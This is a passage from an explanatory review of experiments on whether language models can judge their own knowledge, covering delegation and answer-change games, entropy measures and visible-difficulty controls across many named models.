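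Many models had a reliable positive correlation, but the highest for any model on any question set was 0.3. If a model gets half the questions right and chooses to answer half, a correlation of 0.3 means it answers 65% of the questions it can get right and 35% of those it can't. Newer models generally did better, but few models succeeded on all four sets. *Metacognition and Self-Modeling in LLMs*, an interim report on the project, covered 11 models and used a similar measure with fewer controls. It lists five that succeeded on all four sets: Grok 3, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and DeepSeek's chat model.

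These choices rarely helped the team much. If a model delegates well, its team should score higher than either player would alone. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet's team did, by 5.4 percentage points on GPQA and 8.6 on SimpleQA.

A correct answer in the baseline test is a crude sign of confidence, because a model can guess correctly or be confidently wrong. Where token probabilities were available for multiple-choice questions, Ackerman also measured how widely the model had spread its probability over the four options, using entropy:

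*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ

Entropy is 2 when each of the four options has a probability of 25%, and about 0.24 when one has 97% and the others 1% each. Most of these models delegated more when their baseline entropy was high. For the best model, the partial correlation between the two was almost 0.5. Models with reasoning switched on tended to do worse, but they put nearly all their probability on one option by the time they answered, which left little variation in entropy to measure.

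### Visible difficulty

A model could also delegate well by relying on how hard a question looks. To control for this, Ackerman asked each model with available token probabilities what percentage of college-educated people would get the question right. This estimate covers cues that no list of topics or lengths would capture. Controlling for it might remove too much, though, if a model's estimate for other people partly depends on whether it can answer correctly itself.

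Visible difficulty had a large effect on delegation. The controls together often predicted delegation at least as well as the model's own correctness or entropy did. Models also used some cues badly, since nearly 30% of the cues that reliably predicted delegation were associated with questions on which the models did better than average. For example, several models tended to delegate factual questions that asked for a number, although they were relatively good at those.

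The game reduced the influence of such cues compared with simpler methods. When Ackerman asked models directly how confident they were, their ratings usually followed visible difficulty more closely, and baseline entropy less closely, than their delegation choices did. Ackerman also tried a Pass Game with no teammate, in which a correct answer earned a point, a wrong one lost a point and passing left the score unchanged. The models' estimates of how hard a question would be for people predicted passing better than they predicted delegating, with an AUROC 0.07 higher. This gives some support to the idea that models rely less on learned ideas of what people find hard when they have to respond in an unfamiliar way.

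Ackerman accepts that the controls may have missed some surface cues, so a classifier trained on the full text of the questions would be a stricter test. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) does not test Ackerman's games, but it shows how much such a control can matter. In an earlier experiment, Llama 3.1 8B had learned from examples to predict labels computed from its own hidden states, which looked like access to its internal workings. Singh and colleagues gave a linear classifier only the numbers that the model looks up for each token before its first layer, and it predicted the labels at least as well as Llama had.

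Ackerman doesn't report whether a model's own baseline entropy predicts its delegation better than another model's entropy does. A study of 20 frontier models suggests the difference would be small. Researchers asked the models whether they could answer questions from six benchmarks, and the yes-or-no replies on factual questions mostly followed one shared scale of difficulty. The models differed mainly in how readily they said yes. After the researchers removed the questions on which all the models agreed, confidence hardly predicted performance. But these models stated their confidence directly, and delegation choices may carry more information about the individual model.

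The game also has no equivalent of the trials in which Hampton showed the monkeys no image. Researchers could create one by teaching a model some of the facts and then repeating the questions.

### A bias toward answering

A model can have a useful signal and still score poorly. Suppose that a model would get half the questions right and has a signal that perfectly separates those questions from the rest, but it delegates only one question in 20. Even if it would have got every delegated question wrong, the correlation between being right and answering rather than delegating would be only 0.23.

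OpenAI's models had a strong bias toward answering rather than delegating. Ackerman tested four of them on four question sets, and in all but one case they answered significantly more often than their teammate's ability justified. Ackerman suggests that this bias may explain why GPT-5, the newest of the four, did worse than expected from its general ability. Some models hardly ever delegated, even when the record showed that their teammate had got every question right.

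Grok 3 had the opposite bias. In one case, it passed a question to a teammate who had answered only 5 of 50 correctly, as "a test" of whether the teammate had special knowledge. It also named the answer it would have given, which had a probability of 62% in its baseline test. The interim report found the same general pattern of over- and underconfidence without a teammate, so misjudging the other player does not fully explain the models' behavior.

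Claude Opus 4.1 did poorly for reasons that are harder to identify. When Ackerman allowed longer replies, it often justified its choices by comparing the two players' scores. It gave its own score as 22% in one reply and 64% in another, although the record didn't show which of its answers were right. In a third reply, it wrote that it lacked confident knowledge about a video game question, but chose to answer anyway. Ackerman suggests that no real internal signal guided its decisions. The replies are only weak evidence for that, because a model can act on a signal and still explain its choice badly.

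A model's confidence during the game may also differ from the confidence measured in the baseline test. When models chose to answer a question, their answer differed from their baseline answer nearly 30% of the time. The record of earlier questions and the new instructions apparently changed many close decisions. Removing the questions with changed answers from the analysis reduced the advantage of newer models but did not eliminate it.

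### What the signal represents

In the standard game, the letter for delegating competes with the letters for the four answers. This response competition could explain the results, as it could when GPT-4o was offered abstaining as option 5.

Ackerman therefore ran a version in which the model first chooses only whether to answer or delegate, and is shown the question again if it chooses to answer. Among selected models that had done well in the main game, choices generally still followed baseline entropy, though less closely. So competition between answer letters can't be the whole explanation, but it may account for part of the original effect. Ackerman points out that the drop could also mean the awkward instructions confused the models.

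The correlation with entropy shows that some form of uncertainty affects the choice to delegate, but not which form. As with GPT-4o's confidence, the cause could be an ambiguous question instead of a missing fact. The model may also have learned in training that it is bad at certain kinds of question. Ackerman considers this last explanation incomplete, because models from several companies succeeded and did as well on obscure factual questions as on science problems. This is a reasonable argument against the idea that developers trained models on these particular kinds of question, but it is less convincing against the idea that models have a general habit of doubting obscure questions.

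Singh and colleagues set a higher standard for introspection, under which a model must represent something about its own representations. A state that merely varies with uncertainty and affects the output would not qualify. They compare such a state to a simple rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceed a certain size, which could be very accurate without monitoring anything. But a refusal can depend on self-knowledge, in the sense used for the other experiments, without meeting that standard.

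### The Second Chance Game

The Delegate Game tests whether a model can judge its chance of being right, while the Second Chance Game tests whether it can anticipate which answer it will give. In the second game, the model sees a question from the baseline test again, but not its own earlier answer. The prompt states that this answer was wrong, whether or not it was, and instructs the model to choose a different one. To comply, the model has to work out what it would have said and avoid it.

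Answers can change simply because the prompt is different, so Ackerman also ran a neutral version that tells the model its answer was "lost in transmission" and asks it to choose again. The score is

(change rate when told the answer was wrong − change rate when told it was lost) / (1 − change rate when told it was lost)

If a model changes 20% of its answers in the neutral version and 50% when told its answers were wrong, its score is 0.30/0.80, or 0.375. A model that always avoided its earlier answer would score 1. Many models scored above zero, but the best changed their answers only about half as often as they should have.

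Ackerman considered three ways a model might change its answer without anticipating it: the model could pick an option at random, deliberately pick an implausible one, or somehow make its choice noisier. Ackerman tested these explanations on ten models using the multiple-choice sets, again running two of the models with reasoning both on and off, which gave 12 configurations. Nine of the 12 changed their answers more than in the neutral version on the science questions, and ten did so on the factual ones.

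Random choice doesn't explain any of these successes, because the models did better than chance on questions they had originally got wrong. If a model anticipates its first choice and avoids it, it should usually move to its second choice. A random pick from the three remaining options would be the second choice 33% of the time. If the model adds noise, its probabilities should be more spread out than in the baseline test. The interim report gives figures for four models.

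| Model | Moved to its second choice, science | Moved to its second choice, facts | Change in entropy, science | Change in entropy, facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 43.5% | 73.1% | −0.16 | −0.07 |
| GPT-4.1 | 56.7% | 70.8% | −0.39 | −0.20 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 60.9% | 60.6% | +0.19 | +0.30 |
| Grok 3 | 71.1% | 60.5% | +0.10 | +0.18 |

All four models usually moved to their second choice more often than chance would predict, which is evidence that they weren't deliberately choosing implausible options. Noise could also produce this pattern, because a small disturbance is most likely to change a close decision to the second choice. The entropy figures are therefore the more important test, and only the two OpenAI models pass it. In the full study, only GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o mini passed every test on both sets of questions. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite without reasoning passed every test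 only on the science questions, and Claude 3 Haiku showed no effect on either set.

Even in these successes, the models changed far fewer than 75% of their answers, and they changed more often when they had been unsure. Someone who could anticipate their own answers would change them every time, unless they were unsure which option they had picked, and even then a random choice among four options would change the answer 75% of the time. Ackerman concludes that if the models simulate their own answers, they do it differently from people.

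A model could also use a strategy that Ackerman doesn't test. A message that an answer was wrong also suggests that the question has a tempting wrong answer, so the model could avoid whichever option would look most obvious to anyone. It would often end up with its own second choice, and its probabilities need not become more spread out. Questions on which GPT-4o and another model first gave different answers could help to test this. If GPT-4o can anticipate its own answers, it should avoid its own first choice more than the other model's.

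The Second Chance Game provides only indirect evidence about refusals. A model could anticipate its wrong answer perfectly without any sign that the answer is wrong, as may happen when it recalls a false answer about a famous person. But if a refusal depends on trying to retrieve the fact, some result of that attempt must be available before the model begins its reply. The OpenAI results suggest that information about a likely answer can affect the first token.

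### A later game with newer models

The closest follow-up tests a different kind of ignorance. Ackerman (2026), in *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling*, gave 28 models released since May 2024 a text game about people who put objects into containers and move them. The model plays one of the characters. If its character leaves the room while others stay, a container's contents may change without the character seeing it. If the character must then name those contents, the model should give up half a point to ask its teammate. If the character saw the final contents, the model should pass and keep the half point.

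Without written reasoning, no model did notably better than chance at deciding when its own character needed to ask. The newest models did as well as people at recognising when other characters lacked information, so they had not generally misunderstood the game. With written reasoning, several recent models also did as well as people at recognising when their own character lacked information.

This result doesn't refute the Delegate Game's findings. A careful reader can tell from events in the story what the character doesn't know, without access to the model's memory. A model could therefore fail here and still have a good signal for the facts it learned in training. Success with reasoning is also limited evidence of such a signal, because a model can write down who was in the room and use those notes to answer.
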